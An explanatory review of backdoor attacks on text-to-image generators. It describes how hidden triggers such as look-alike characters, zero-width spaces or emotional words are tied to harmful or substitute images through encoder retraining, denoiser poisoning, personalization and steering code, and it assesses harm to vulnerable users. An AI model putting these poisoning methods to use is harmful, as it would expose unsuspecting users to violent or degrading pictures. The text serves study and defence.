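# Image generators with a hidden trigger that makes them produce harmful pictures

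## What a backdoored image generator is

A text-to-image model turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Most people who use one rely on a model that somebody else trained, and whoever trains or handles the model can plant behaviour in it that ordinary use does not reveal. In an example from *EmoAttack* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the original model and an altered version both draw an ordinary dog for the prompt "A dog on the grass". When the user describes the dog as "sad" or "sorrowful", the original still draws a dog, but the altered model produces a violent or disturbing picture.

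The altered model has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately added and that appears only when the prompt contains a specific trigger. Where this behaviour can be built into the model depends on how the model makes a picture.

### From prompt to picture

Most research on these backdoors concerns diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. The usual test subject is Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available diffusion models that dates from 2022. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, set out its stages in order. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In Stable Diffusion the encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures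 with captions. The program also draws a block of random numbers, which is the starting noise. The denoiser works on this block over many steps and uses the embedding at each one. All of this happens on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result to full size at the end. In one line:

picture = decoder( denoiser( noise, text encoder( prompt ) ) )

The denoiser acquires its skill from captioned pictures. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, gives the procedure. The developer takes a real picture and mixes noise into it,

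noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise,

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the noise grows. The denoiser receives the noisy picture, the step number and the embedding of the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the denoiser to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that the developer really added. After enough examples it can start from pure noise and work backwards to a picture that fits a caption.

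The link between the word "dog" and the look of a dog therefore exists only in the numbers that the encoder and the denoiser learned in training, and the model has no separate dictionary to check it against. Someone can change what the model draws for a word by changing those numbers or the examples they were learned from. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reviews published attacks on both parts. Some retrain the text encoder so that certain prompts produce the wrong embedding, and others alter the denoiser instead.

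Generators of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep this order of stages but replace the parts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had one small text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) counts three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in a later model, HiDream-I1. Some newer systems use a language model as the text encoder, and the one described in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) also accepts pictures. *SeFi-Image* (2026) explains that language models cope better with long prompts, counting, spatial relations and multiple languages. Early denoisers were U-Nets, networks that shrink the picture and then enlarge it again. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng, 2026) traces the move from these to transformers, the design behind language models. Many recent generators also train by flow matching, which teaches the network to follow a straight path from noise to picture.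 Feng treats flow matching and diffusion as closely related methods that differ mainly in the path and in the quantity the network predicts.

A language model may also rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the encoder. *Lens* (2026), a Microsoft team's report on a generator of that name, describes a "reasoner" that makes the prompt longer and more detailed, and calls such rewriting standard practice in modern systems. If a backdoor is triggered by a particular word, the rewriter could remove that word or add it when the user never wrote it.

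Some commercial generators depart further from the diffusion design. OpenAI (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, meaning that the model builds the output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues could not test closed models, because outsiders cannot retrain them. They expected their results to carry over to closed diffusion models, because those also turn text into embeddings that guide the picture. That is a reasonable guess for diffusion models, but there is less reason to expect the same results from a system like GPT-4o's.

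### Trigger, target content and poisoning

The trigger is whatever in the prompt activates the backdoor. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) runs its tests on attacks whose triggers include an invisible character, a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o", the phrase "beautiful cat" and the sentence "I like this photo." In *EmoAttack*, the trigger is a kind of meaning that many different words can express.

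The target content is what the attacker wants the trigger to produce. Chen and colleagues classify it by how much of the user's request survives. An attacker can replace the entire scene, swap one object for another, impose a visual style, or change what the figures are doing to each other. Their own demonstrations are harmless. In one, a request for a dog on a bench produces a bird on the bench when the prompt contains the Cyrillic "o". When the target content is harmful, a picture that ignores the request looks like a malfunction, but one that shows the requested dog with a wound added looks like the model's interpretation of the prompt.

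Poisoning means putting a backdoor into a model through tampered training examples. Wu and colleagues use the terms differently. They describe backdoor attacks as a special case of targeted poisoning in which the prompt must contain an extra trigger, and they set their own attack apart because it responds to a plain phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Their attack differs little from a backdoor, since in both cases somebody has arranged for certain words to produce certain pictures, and it is simpler to say that the trigger in their attack is "cat". Some attackers add a backdoor without poisoning, by editing the model's numbers directly, which requires no training pictures.

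### The two conditions

Wei and colleagues write the attacker's task as a pair of requirements. If D is the distance between two collections of pictures and ε is a small number, then

- without the trigger, D(altered model's pictures, clean model's pictures) < ε;
- with the trigger, D(altered model's pictures, target content) < ε.

(They call the measured quantity a similarity, but the inequalities only make sense if a small value means the pictures are alike.) Wu and colleagues call the same two aims the *stealth goal*, which is to stay close to the clean model, and the *attack goal*, which is to move close to the target content.

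The comparison is between collections of pictures because a diffusion model produces different pictures from different starting noise. A clean model and an altered one can draw different dogs with nothing wrong with either. The stealth goal requires only that the altered model's dogs, as a group, resemble the clean model's.

A backdoored model must meet both the stealth goal and the attack goal to do covert harm. A model that met only the stealth goal would be an ordinary model, while one that met only the attack goal would show its target content on all sorts of requests, and the first person to try it would discard it. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tied "a photo of a cat" to a hateful meme in Stable Diffusion 2. Pictures resembling the meme also appeared when they asked for a dog, an aeroplane or a truck. They use the term "side effects" for target content that appears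 on prompts the attacker did not intend to affect. They point out that a service owner who notices side effects will not deploy the model, so it harms nobody.

A backdoor can partly achieve either goal. When Chen and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3, a backdoor that replaced one action with another worked on only about three quarters of the prompts that contained the trigger, while one that imposed a style worked on nearly all of them. A success rate of three quarters may well be enough for someone who wants to distress people.

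### Two yardsticks: CLIP score and FID

Researchers check these conditions mostly with two numbers. The CLIP score measures how closely a picture matches a text or another picture. CLIP turns both into embeddings, and the score reflects how nearly those point in the same direction. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, pictures made from ordinary prompts mostly score around 0.25 against their own text, so a score that would seem low as a percentage can belong to a good picture. Researchers compare triggered pictures with the target content to test the attack goal, and ordinary pictures with their own prompts to test the stealth goal.

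The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts each picture into numbers, and the FID is the distance between the two resulting sets, so a lower score is better. By this measure, a backdoored model meets the stealth goal when its FID stays close to the clean model's.

The basic attack by Wu and colleagues raised the FID from about 40 to about 92 in the worst of four cases, which is a visible collapse. Chen and colleagues had an easier time of it on Stable Diffusion 3. The clean model's FID was 24.46, and the versions they backdoored with their lightest method came out between 24.29 and 25.01, although the trigger worked on 77 to 100% of the prompts that contained it. On ordinary prompts those versions even had slightly higher CLIP scores than the clean model. That last result deserves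 little weight, because it rests on 50 captions, but the FID comparison uses 10,000. (FID values from the two papers do not compare with each other, since the models and sample sizes differ.)

Both stealth figures come from prompts without the trigger. A service owner therefore can't use a good FID to rule out a backdoor, because it measures general image quality, which a successful attacker deliberately preserves.

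### Who knows what

A backdoored image generator involves an attacker, a service owner and a user. The attacker alters the model, and knows the trigger and the target content. The service owner, a person or company, offers the generator to the public. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so owners often take one from a model-sharing site or pay somebody else to train it, and Wu and colleagues base their scenario on this dependence. The owner knows where the model came from and how it performs on the prompts they happened to try. The user knows least, because they see a text box on a web page and have no reason to suspect that a particular word behaves differently from the rest. If a disturbing picture appears, the user cannot tell whether the cause is a fault in the model, deliberate tampering or their own wording. The user is the one exposed to the picture, and the owner may lose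 users' trust.

The studies differ on how much the attacker controls. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker runs the whole fine-tuning process, the further training that adapts an existing model. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can access only the text encoders, which people often swap in and out of a generator as separate components.

A more important difference is who supplies the trigger. Nobody types a Cyrillic "o" into an English prompt by accident, so a backdoor of that kind stays inactive until the attacker gets the character into a victim's prompt. Chen and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because users copy prompts from untrusted sources and prompt-rewriting tools can insert odd characters. Their experiments test neither route, because the researchers added the trigger to the prompts themselves. With an everyday trigger such as "cat" or "sad", the attacker has nothing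 more to do once the model is in service, because users will sooner or later type the word on their own. Testers will type it too, so a common word makes both harm and discovery more likely. This trade-off comes up in nearly every design.

### Coaxing and accidents

Two other problems produce pictures similar to those from a backdoor, and the press and the research literature sometimes treat all three as the same. One is jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt to get forbidden pictures out of a model that nobody has tampered with. Gu's survey covers many such methods. The user wants the picture, and the model can produce it because of its original training data. Wu and colleagues call this passive exploitation, and note that the user still has to pass the pictures on before anyone else comes to harm. With a backdoor, the picture goes directly to a person who asked for something innocent.

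Models without a backdoor also sometimes accidentally produce violent or sexual pictures from harmless prompts, because their training data contained such material. Gu's example is the prompt "a gorgeous woman", which can produce nudity. This looks the same as a backdoor to the user, but nobody chose the word or the picture, and the fault appears in every copy of the model.

Personalization is more closely related to backdooring. It fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures so that it learns a new subject, such as the owner's dog, and ties it to a word. Gu remarks that this can be viewed as a form of backdoor. The technical resemblance is strong, because a word that used to mean little now produces specific content while the rest of the model stays much as it was. The difference is that the person who personalizes a model knows the word and wants the result.

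A service owner who has both the suspect model and a clean copy of the original can often tell a backdoor from a jailbreak or an accident by running the same prompt on both. A jailbreak prompt, or one that produces harmful pictures by accident, tends to do so in both copies, whereas a backdoor shows only in the altered one. To find a backdoor this way, the owner needs a prompt that contains the trigger, which they do not know.

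## How a trigger word is tied to a harmful image

An attacker can change what a model draws for a word by altering the text encoder, retraining the denoiser, or adding a new word through personalization. Studies from 2022 and 2023 demonstrated each method on early Stable Diffusion models, using harmless target content such as cats and oil paintings. The methods change different parameters of the model, which affects how reliably the trigger works and how much the attack affects the model's other outputs.

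### In the text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, retrained only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the picture-making part unchanged. They used two identical copies of the encoder, a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that training adjusts. When a prompt contains the trigger, training moves the student's embedding towards the teacher's embedding of a different description that the attacker chose. Training also keeps the student's embeddings close to the teacher's for prompts without the trigger.

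The denoiser then works normally, but from the wrong instructions. In the paper's main illustration, a user asks for boats on a lake, but one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic, and the model produces a well-made picture of the singer Rick Astley instead. The attacker can also have the trigger add an attribute that changes only the style of the requested scene. Most of the experiments used look-alike characters as triggers, though emojis and whole words also worked.

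Struppek and colleagues measured how closely the embeddings and the finished pictures matched the attacker's description. They gave no overall success rate because they thought a single percentage would describe an image generator's behaviour poorly. By their measure, one encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character, and still produce the intended content, although the embeddings matched less closely as the number of backdoors grew. Changing one character was usually enough, but for some prompts, traces of the original request remained until the researchers changed several. Attribute backdoors sometimes failed to alter celebrities' appearance.

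A backdoor in the encoder can only call up pictures that the denoiser can already make. Struppek and colleagues point out that it would fail in a generator that cannot produce the content the attacker wants, for instance because its developers filtered the training data, but they add that such filtering is hard at scale. The backdoors also remain in the altered encoder when somebody reuses it elsewhere. When the researchers put an altered encoder into an image-search system, the trigger characters brought up pictures that matched the attacker's descriptions.

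### In the denoiser

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) used the same model but retrained the denoiser and left the encoder unchanged. The main trigger was a zero-width space, which the encoder processes but a human reader cannot see. The encoder's output still represents "a dog" along with the invisible character, and the denoiser learns to generate something else when it receives this combination.

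Researchers have tried tying triggers to three kinds of change: a fixed patch in the corner of the picture, the replacement of one object by another, and a change of style. For the patch, they train the denoiser on pictures that contain it. For objects and styles, they use a clean copy of the denoiser to supply the training targets. For example, given "dog" with the trigger, the altered denoiser learns to predict the noise that the clean copy would predict for "cat", so the many denoising steps together produce a cat.

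Zhai and colleagues measured success with classifiers trained to recognise the target content in a picture. The patch appeared in 88.5 to 98.8% of triggered pictures, depending on the design. Dogs became cats in 65.8%, motorbikes became bicycles in 73%, and the three styles appeared in 60.1 to 75.7%. The FID on ordinary prompts barely changed. It was 12.97 for the clean model and 12.75 to 13.44 for the backdoored models.

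The patch is probably easier because it is the same pixels in the same place every time, whereas a cat has to fit each new scene. Harmful pictures that blend into the user's request also require a change of meaning, so the lower figures are the better guide to them. Zhai and colleagues looked at attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the prompt affects each region of the picture. For the dog-to-cat backdoor, the trigger acted mainly on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish the two animals. A user who asked for a dog in an upturned umbrella would therefore get a cat in an upturned umbrella.

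### Through personalization

The encoder and denoiser attacks retrain a large component on many examples. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) needed only four to six pictures in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used the ordinary personalization procedure but mislabeled the pictures, for example by labeling photographs of one particular dog "beautiful car". A user who later asks for a beautiful car on a road gets a picture of that dog. An accidental mismatch is unlikely to have this effect, because the trigger almost never worked when only one or two of six pictures showed the wrong subject.

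A trigger word can be tied to a specific individual as well as to a kind of thing. Zhai and colleagues' method produces a cat but not a particular one, whereas personalization reproduces a specific animal or object. Huang and colleagues consider targeting an individual more dangerous, since a picture of a recognisable politician can do damage that a picture of an unspecified person cannot.

Researchers compared two personalization methods on Stable Diffusion. Textual Inversion adds the trigger phrase, such as "beautiful car", to the text encoder's vocabulary as a single entry with a new embedding. It changes nothing else, so "beautiful" and "car" keep their old meanings when they appear apart. DreamBooth adds no new entry and instead retrains the denoiser to respond differently to existing words. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of trigger and target, and used CLIP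 to decide whether each picture looked more like the object named in the trigger or the attacker's object.

Textual Inversion succeeded in 99.3% of cases. DreamBooth succeeded in 44 to 100%, and it damaged the rest of the model so badly that a service owner would quickly notice. When the prompt was for an ordinary backpack, CLIP detected one in 98% of the clean model's pictures, but in an average of only 9% of those from the DreamBooth versions.

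Huang and colleagues compare their 99.3% with 69.4% for Zhai and colleagues' method. The 69.4% equals the average of the two object results Zhai and colleagues published, so it probably does not come from a test on the same prompts. Huang and colleagues also used very simple prompts of the form "a photo of a ...". Textual Inversion may well be more reliable, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

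### The shared objective

Training needs a single number to reduce, so the attacker combines the attack goal and the stealth goal into one. In schematic form,

loss = *w* × distance( altered model with trigger, target content ) + (1 − *w*) × distance( altered model without trigger, clean model without trigger ),

where *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about each part. The first part is the attack term and the second is the preservation term. Struppek and colleagues measure both distances between embeddings. Zhai and colleagues measure them between predictions of noise.

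Huang and colleagues reuse the ordinary personalization procedure, which freezes most of the model instead of using a preservation term. This is enough for Textual Inversion, because the new embedding is used only when the label appears. DreamBooth changes the denoiser itself, which has to connect "beautiful car" with a dog while still connecting "car" with cars. The researchers describe the model as confused between the two, which accounts for DreamBooth's lower success rate and the damage to backpacks.

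How much the attack and preservation terms conflict depends on the trigger. Ordinary prompts contain no zero-width spaces, so the model can learn an exception for that character with little effect on ordinary pictures. When Zhai and colleagues gave the attack term more weight, the model reproduced the patch more accurately and the FID stayed about the same. When they dropped the preservation term and simply mixed tampered examples into the training data, both the patch and the ordinary pictures were worse.

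The attack and preservation terms conflict more when the trigger consists of everyday words. Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger and found that the patch also appeared on prompts that contained only some of these words. The attack term trains the model to react to "love" as part of the trigger, while the preservation term trains it not to react to "love" anywhere else. They suppressed the stray patches by extending the preservation term, but the trigger then worked only when the whole phrase stood at the beginning of the prompt. An attacker who hopes that users will type the trigger by chance is then much less likely to succeed.

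### Why a backdoor spreads to related meanings

Zhai and colleagues trained their dog-to-cat backdoor on captions containing the words "dog" and "dogs". When they typed "puppy" together with the trigger, the model drew a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in those captions. They concluded that the backdoor works on meanings and doesn't just swap one word for another.

The way embeddings work can explain this. The encoder places "puppy" close to "dog", and the difference between them represents youth. A denoiser generally responds in similar ways to similar embeddings, so training that changes its response to "dog" also changes its response to nearby words. The model was not trained to change the animal's age, so the replacement animal was still young. Zhai and colleagues showed only example pictures and did not count how often this happened.

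In this experiment, the backdoor also replaced objects other than the one it was trained to replace, but the prompt still had to contain the invisible character. If the trigger is an ordinary word instead of a zero-width space, words with similar meanings can also activate the backdoor. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *THEMIS* with backdoors they had built for a protective purpose. They grouped trigger words by meaning during training, and synonyms outside the list then activated the backdoor too. For example, after training on the phrase "on fire", the word "fire" alone activated it.

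*EmoAttack* uses the same property with its emotional trigger, so the attacker does not have to predict the user's exact words. However, each additional word that works as a trigger also makes the attack more likely to be discovered.

### Newer diffusion models

Using several text encoders makes an encoder attack harder, but only for some kinds of target content. Chen and colleagues applied Struppek's method separately to the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, two from CLIP and a larger one called T5, and then tried every combination of altered and clean encoders. They needed to alter all three to replace the entire scene, which succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 70% when they altered only the two CLIP encoders. Swapping one object for another required altering only the larger of the two CLIP encoders and worked every time. Changing the style required altering both CLIP encoders.

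This is probably because a clean encoder still describes the user's request, so the denoiser receives conflicting descriptions. A clean encoder offers the least protection against backdoors that keep most of the request. Backdoors that change what the figures do to each other were the exception, since their success rate stayed at about three quarters even when the researchers altered all three encoders. Chen and colleagues suspect that the denoiser determines much of how figures interact.

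Learned backdoors also affect generators newer than the 2022 models. Chen and colleagues report that an attack called TWIST (2025) made FLUX draw a cat for "dog" by altering only one of the generator's two text encoders. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* covers Stable Diffusion XL in its main experiments and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer, in a further test.

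The target images in these experiments are nearly always harmless. The 30 backdoored models in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) have targets such as a white teapot, ducks in a river and a flamingo, and Chen and colleagues turned dogs into cats and cups. Harmless targets make the experiments safe to publish, but they don't show whether a trigger could make newer generators produce violent images, since developers may have filtered the training data or added other safeguards.

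In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor into the code that runs the text encoder, instead of training it on examples. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1, with violence and nudity as target content. For violence, they compared the numbers inside the encoder for descriptions with and without violence, and took the average difference as a direction that represents violence. They added this direction to the code, along with a check for a Cyrillic "o" in the word "of". If the check finds the character, the code shifts the encoder's numbers in that direction, and the denoiser draws the requested scene with violence added.

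This design needs no preservation term, because without the trigger the model runs the same calculation as the clean model. The trigger also cannot spread to related words, because the code looks for one exact character. The researchers used a second AI model, InstructBLIP, to check whether each picture contained violence or nudity. All the prompts behind the following figures described innocent scenes.

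| Model | Violence, everyday photo captions | Violence, second set of harmless prompts | Nudity, everyday photo captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 27.0% | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 52.4% | 76.8% | 46.9% |
| FLUX-1 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 90.5% |

Without the trigger, all of these rates were below 1%. There were 10,481 photo captions and 1,600 items in the second set, so chance cannot explain the difference. Briglia and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger in the newer models because their text encoders are more expressive. The rates also depend on how far the attacker shifts the numbers, so they are a doubtful way to rank the models by vulnerability. InstructBLIP answered only yes or no, so a "yes" doesn't show how severe or distressing a picture was.

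These results show that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1 can draw violence in response to an innocent request if something alters the embedding in the right way. Chen and colleagues show that an attacker can train the encoders of a closely related model to make comparable alterations when a prompt contains a trigger. Together, these findings make it plausible that an attacker could train the newer models to produce violent images in response to a trigger, but they are weaker evidence than a direct test. Chen and colleagues' lower success with actions also suggests that violence between figures might be harder to teach than swapping a dog for a cat.

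### Generators that are not diffusion models

In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to autoregressive models, which build their output from small coded pieces called tokens. They studied LIQUID and Janus-Pro, which each produce text and pictures with a single network. The training follows the same principle as in earlier attacks, although these models have no denoiser. For LIQUID, they trained a copy of the model to respond to the trigger as a clean copy responds to the target description, and used ordinary prompts to preserve normal behaviour.

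The altered LIQUID model produced the target content in 55% of cases when the trigger was the everyday word "cool". The attack on Janus-Pro had an average success rate of 63.1%. For that attack, the researchers assumed that the attacker could only add tampered examples to the training data and could not alter the model directly. The target content included company logos, a rainbow flag, an anarchy symbol and people smoking, but nothing violent.

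With these models, an attacker can also manipulate the accompanying text. Once the model has drawn a logo, that logo influences what it generates next. Braun and colleagues trained the model to follow such a picture with matching words, for instance praise for the brand. They expect the picture and text together to be more convincing than either alone. The same method could presumably make a model add a degrading comment to a degrading picture, though they did not try this.

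GPT-4o also generates images autoregressively, so the results weaken the argument that such systems are immune by design. The results do not include a success rate for a closed commercial product.

### Backdoors that block misuse

The same technique can prevent harmful pictures if the trigger is a harmful request and the target content is innocent. Struppek and colleagues used their method to make an encoder ignore words associated with nudity. This works only for the words they chose. They note that a prompt about taking a shower might still produce a naked figure.

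Wu, Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to concepts that people share online. A person who has taught Stable Diffusion a new subject through Textual Inversion can publish the resulting embedding, a file of about 30 kilobytes, on a site such as Civitai. Anyone who downloads it can place the subject in a false or humiliating scene. *THEMIS* lets the creator build backdoors into the embedding before publishing it, with sensitive words as triggers. For example, a prompt for a painting of the Eiffel Tower works normally, but asking for the tower on fire produces a red teapot.

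The training objective again has an attack term and a preservation term, but here only a single embedding changes. The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an older latent diffusion model, in four cases covering deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content. One hundred people, who were not told that the study was about protection, judged whether the pictures matched the forbidden prompts. With the backdoor, 95 to 100% of the pictures did not match. Without it, 2 to 47% did not match, because generators sometimes fail to follow a prompt.

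In some cases, protection made ordinary pictures resemble the original subject slightly less. In the test on sexual material with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the CLIP score between the two fell from 0.85 to 0.80. The method also assumes that someone who wants to misuse the concept cannot train their own embedding. That may hold for a private individual whose photographs are hard to obtain, but anyone can find enough pictures of the Eiffel Tower to make an embedding without the teapot.

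## Whether such an attack could reach and harm vulnerable people

Wei and colleagues argue that an emotional trigger could turn an image generator against particular groups, including veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and people with depression. Their argument assumes both that the trigger would single out vulnerable people from other users and that the pictures would injure them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the trigger could reach mainly vulnerable people but produce pictures that are merely unpleasant, or it could expose all users equally to damaging ones.

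### The claim and the measurements

Wei and colleagues assembled 70 cases for their experiments, each linking one set of disturbing pictures to one emotion. They sorted the pictures into eleven subjects and named the people they expected each subject to hurt, including disaster survivors, people who have had serious injuries, and children. They matched subjects to groups by their own judgement and do not report testing these matches with members of the groups.

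By CLIP score, the emotional words usually produced images close to the target content, but that score doesn't measure how a picture affects the viewer. The only human data are 50 survey responses rating how well pictures fitted the text, how violent they looked and how natural they seemed. Nobody was asked how the pictures made them feel, and the researchers don't say whether any respondent belonged to one of the vulnerable groups.

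They also imagine that an attacker would first profile users by collecting background information that reveals a psychological weakness. An attacker who already knows which users are veterans doesn't need the emotional trigger word to select them, so the word only determines when the picture appears. A single model that serves everybody could not use the profile, because it receives the prompt but not the user's history. The attacker would therefore have to control which users reach the tampered copy.

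Wei and colleagues also replaced the disturbing pictures with ones they considered good for people with depression, soldiers, lonely people and autistic children, and described the results as showing "therapeutic effects". Their evidence is again the pictures themselves. A therapeutic effect is a change in a person, so a test would have to compare people who received soothing pictures with similar people who did not. It is also unclear why anyone would use a hidden trigger for this, since a service could offer comforting pictures openly, and someone who asks for a sorrowful scene may well want one.

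### How depression shows in language

An attacker who does no profiling can single out vulnerable people only if they write differently from others. Good evidence shows that people with depression do, though the differences are mostly small.

The best-documented difference is in the use of "I", "me" and "my". *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that people with depression use these words more often. It describes the relationship as relatively weak but well replicated, and present in speech and writing, in public and private language, and across ages and genders.

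The subject that people are talking about matters a good deal. In *Me, myself, and I*, participants recalled a negative memory and a positive one, and the researchers correlated their use of first-person words with their symptoms. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For negative memories, the correlation with depressive symptoms was 0.46 among patients with anorexia nervosa and 0.58 among people without depression, but −0.03 among patients with major depression. For positive memories, none of the groups showed a statistically significant correlation. (The result for the depressed patients doesn't mean that they talk like everyone else. It means that, within that group, the more severely depressed patients did not use "I" more than the others.)

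*Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* links depressive symptoms to the language people use in negative stories about their own lives, but not in positive ones. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that students with symptoms used more first-person words only when recalling something negative. In Korean, where speakers often leave out the pronoun, *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person words and the severity of depression in patients with bipolar disorder. An attacker therefore could not assume that a marker of depression found in English would work in another language.

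First-person words are a poor guide to who wrote an image prompt, because prompts like "a dog on the grass" don't contain any. Words for negative feelings are a better candidate because they can describe a scene as well as a person. In the review of reviews, people with depression used more words for pain, sadness and anger, and fewer positive ones. The Korean study found the same pattern, and the students studied by Wang and colleagues used more negative words in both memory tasks. But some of the markers in the review are ordinary words such as "sleep" and "worry", which people type for many different reasons.

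The larger problem is that this research looked at people talking about themselves, while someone who writes an image prompt is describing a picture. In *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, for example, children and adolescents who wrote to a counselling service about their troubles were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms if they used "I" frequently. Someone writing an image prompt may call a dog "sorrowful" because they feel low, because they are illustrating a children's story, or because they like melancholy paintings. The trigger in the study by Wei and colleagues responds to all three in the same way. To represent each emotion when they built the backdoor, the researchers used example sentences that ChatGPT wrote, so none of them came from a person in distress.

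Most of this evidence also concerns depression and may not carry over to trauma. Even for depression, one cannot infer from a correlation across a group how often a given word correctly identifies one person. Judging a trigger would require knowing how often members of the group type it and how often everyone else does, and Wei and colleagues give neither figure. They also don't show how many people with depression or PTSD use image generators, or how many children do.

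### Why a broad trigger mostly reaches other people

A calculation with invented figures shows why both rates matter. Suppose that 5% of a generator's users belong to a vulnerable group and that everyone writes the same number of prompts. Suppose also that the trigger appears in 10% of the group's prompts and 4% of other users' prompts.

Out of 10,000 prompts, the group writes 500, of which 50 contain the trigger. Other users write 9,500, of which 380 contain it. Members of the group are two and a half times as likely to use the trigger in any one prompt, but other users write 380 of the 430 triggered prompts and so see about 88% of the disturbing pictures.

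In general, if *g* is the group's share of users, *a* is the share of the group's prompts that contain the trigger, and *b* is the share of other people's prompts that do, then

share of triggered prompts from the group = *ga* / ( *ga* + (1 − *g*) *b* ).

If a vulnerable group makes up 5% of users, its members would have to use the trigger word 19 times as often as other users before half of the triggered prompts came from the group. For example, if the word appeared in 4% of other users' prompts, it would have to appear in 76% of the group's. Nothing in the research on language and depression suggests that an everyday emotional word separates people so sharply. A rarer word might be more selective, but most of the group's own prompts would not contain it either.

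Poor selectivity does not protect the vulnerable group. In the example, its members still receive 50 disturbing pictures, and the number grows as they keep using the service. If each prompt is independent of the others, a member who writes 20 prompts has an 88% chance of using the trigger at least once, compared with 56% for other users. Once everyone has written 20 prompts, only about 8% of the people who have seen a disturbing picture belong to the group.

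The result changes if the attacker can influence who uses the model. The figures below use the same invented trigger and change only the group's share of users.

| Vulnerable group's share of users | Share of triggered prompts that come from the group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 60% | 79% |

A general-purpose service might resemble the first row, while a generator supplied to an online support group could resemble the last. There, the trigger does little to select vulnerable people, since a random trigger would already reach them 60% of the time. The attacker selects them mainly by choosing the community, so a service for people in distress has more reason than others to check where its model came from.

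### Short-term distress

In a standard method for studying the effect of disturbing images, healthy volunteers watch a distressing film and then keep a diary of intrusive memories, which are moments of the film that come back to mind involuntarily. *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* cites a combined result from 16 such studies with 458 participants, who had an average of five or six intrusive memories in the week after the film.

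Two newer studies found fewer intrusive memories. In *Effects of doxycycline on intrusive experimental trauma memory*, Meister, Rosi-Andersen and colleagues (2026) showed 80 healthy women 13 minutes of violent film to test whether the drug would reduce such memories, and found that it did not. About nine in ten participants had at least one intrusive memory. The average was 3.47 over eight days, and the memories became less frequent as the week went on. Participants in *Sleep to remember, sleep to protect* averaged 2.24 over six days, and their memories also declined.

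Disturbing footage can therefore return to people's minds for days, even if they are healthy and know they are in an experiment. A single generated picture would probably do less than 13 minutes of film with sound and a story. But the laboratory studies leave out the people most relevant to the claim about vulnerable groups. Meister and colleagues excluded anyone who had experienced interpersonal violence, and a physician screened the volunteers for mental health problems. Those precautions were necessary, but the averages could understate how someone with PTSD would react.

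*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (Kimble, Flack and colleagues, 2021) did include vulnerable people. The researchers recruited 355 students at four American universities and assigned 319 to read passages from a Toni Morrison novel that describe physical and sexual assault. The students could choose a harmless passage from the same book instead, but more than 96% read about the assaults. Across the whole sample, 44 students had enough symptoms for a provisional diagnosis of PTSD.

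Students with higher PTSD scores reported more distress after the reading, but two weeks later neither they nor the students who had experienced an assault reported that it had worsened their trauma symptoms. This is the most direct evidence that a reminder of trauma can upset people with PTSD without making their condition worse. It is a limited guide to backdoors, because the students read words and saw no pictures, had agreed to take part, and could avoid the passage.

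### Lasting injury

Evidence for longer-lasting effects comes mainly from surveys about violent news. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) reviews two decades of this research, much of it by the same three researchers. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, they surveyed 4,675 people in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States. People who had followed the coverage for six or more hours a day in the first week reported more acute stress than people who had been at the scene. People who had seen bloody images more often also had more post-traumatic stress symptoms, more fear of terrorism and poorer daily functioning six months later, even after the researchers adjusted for the total amount of coverage.

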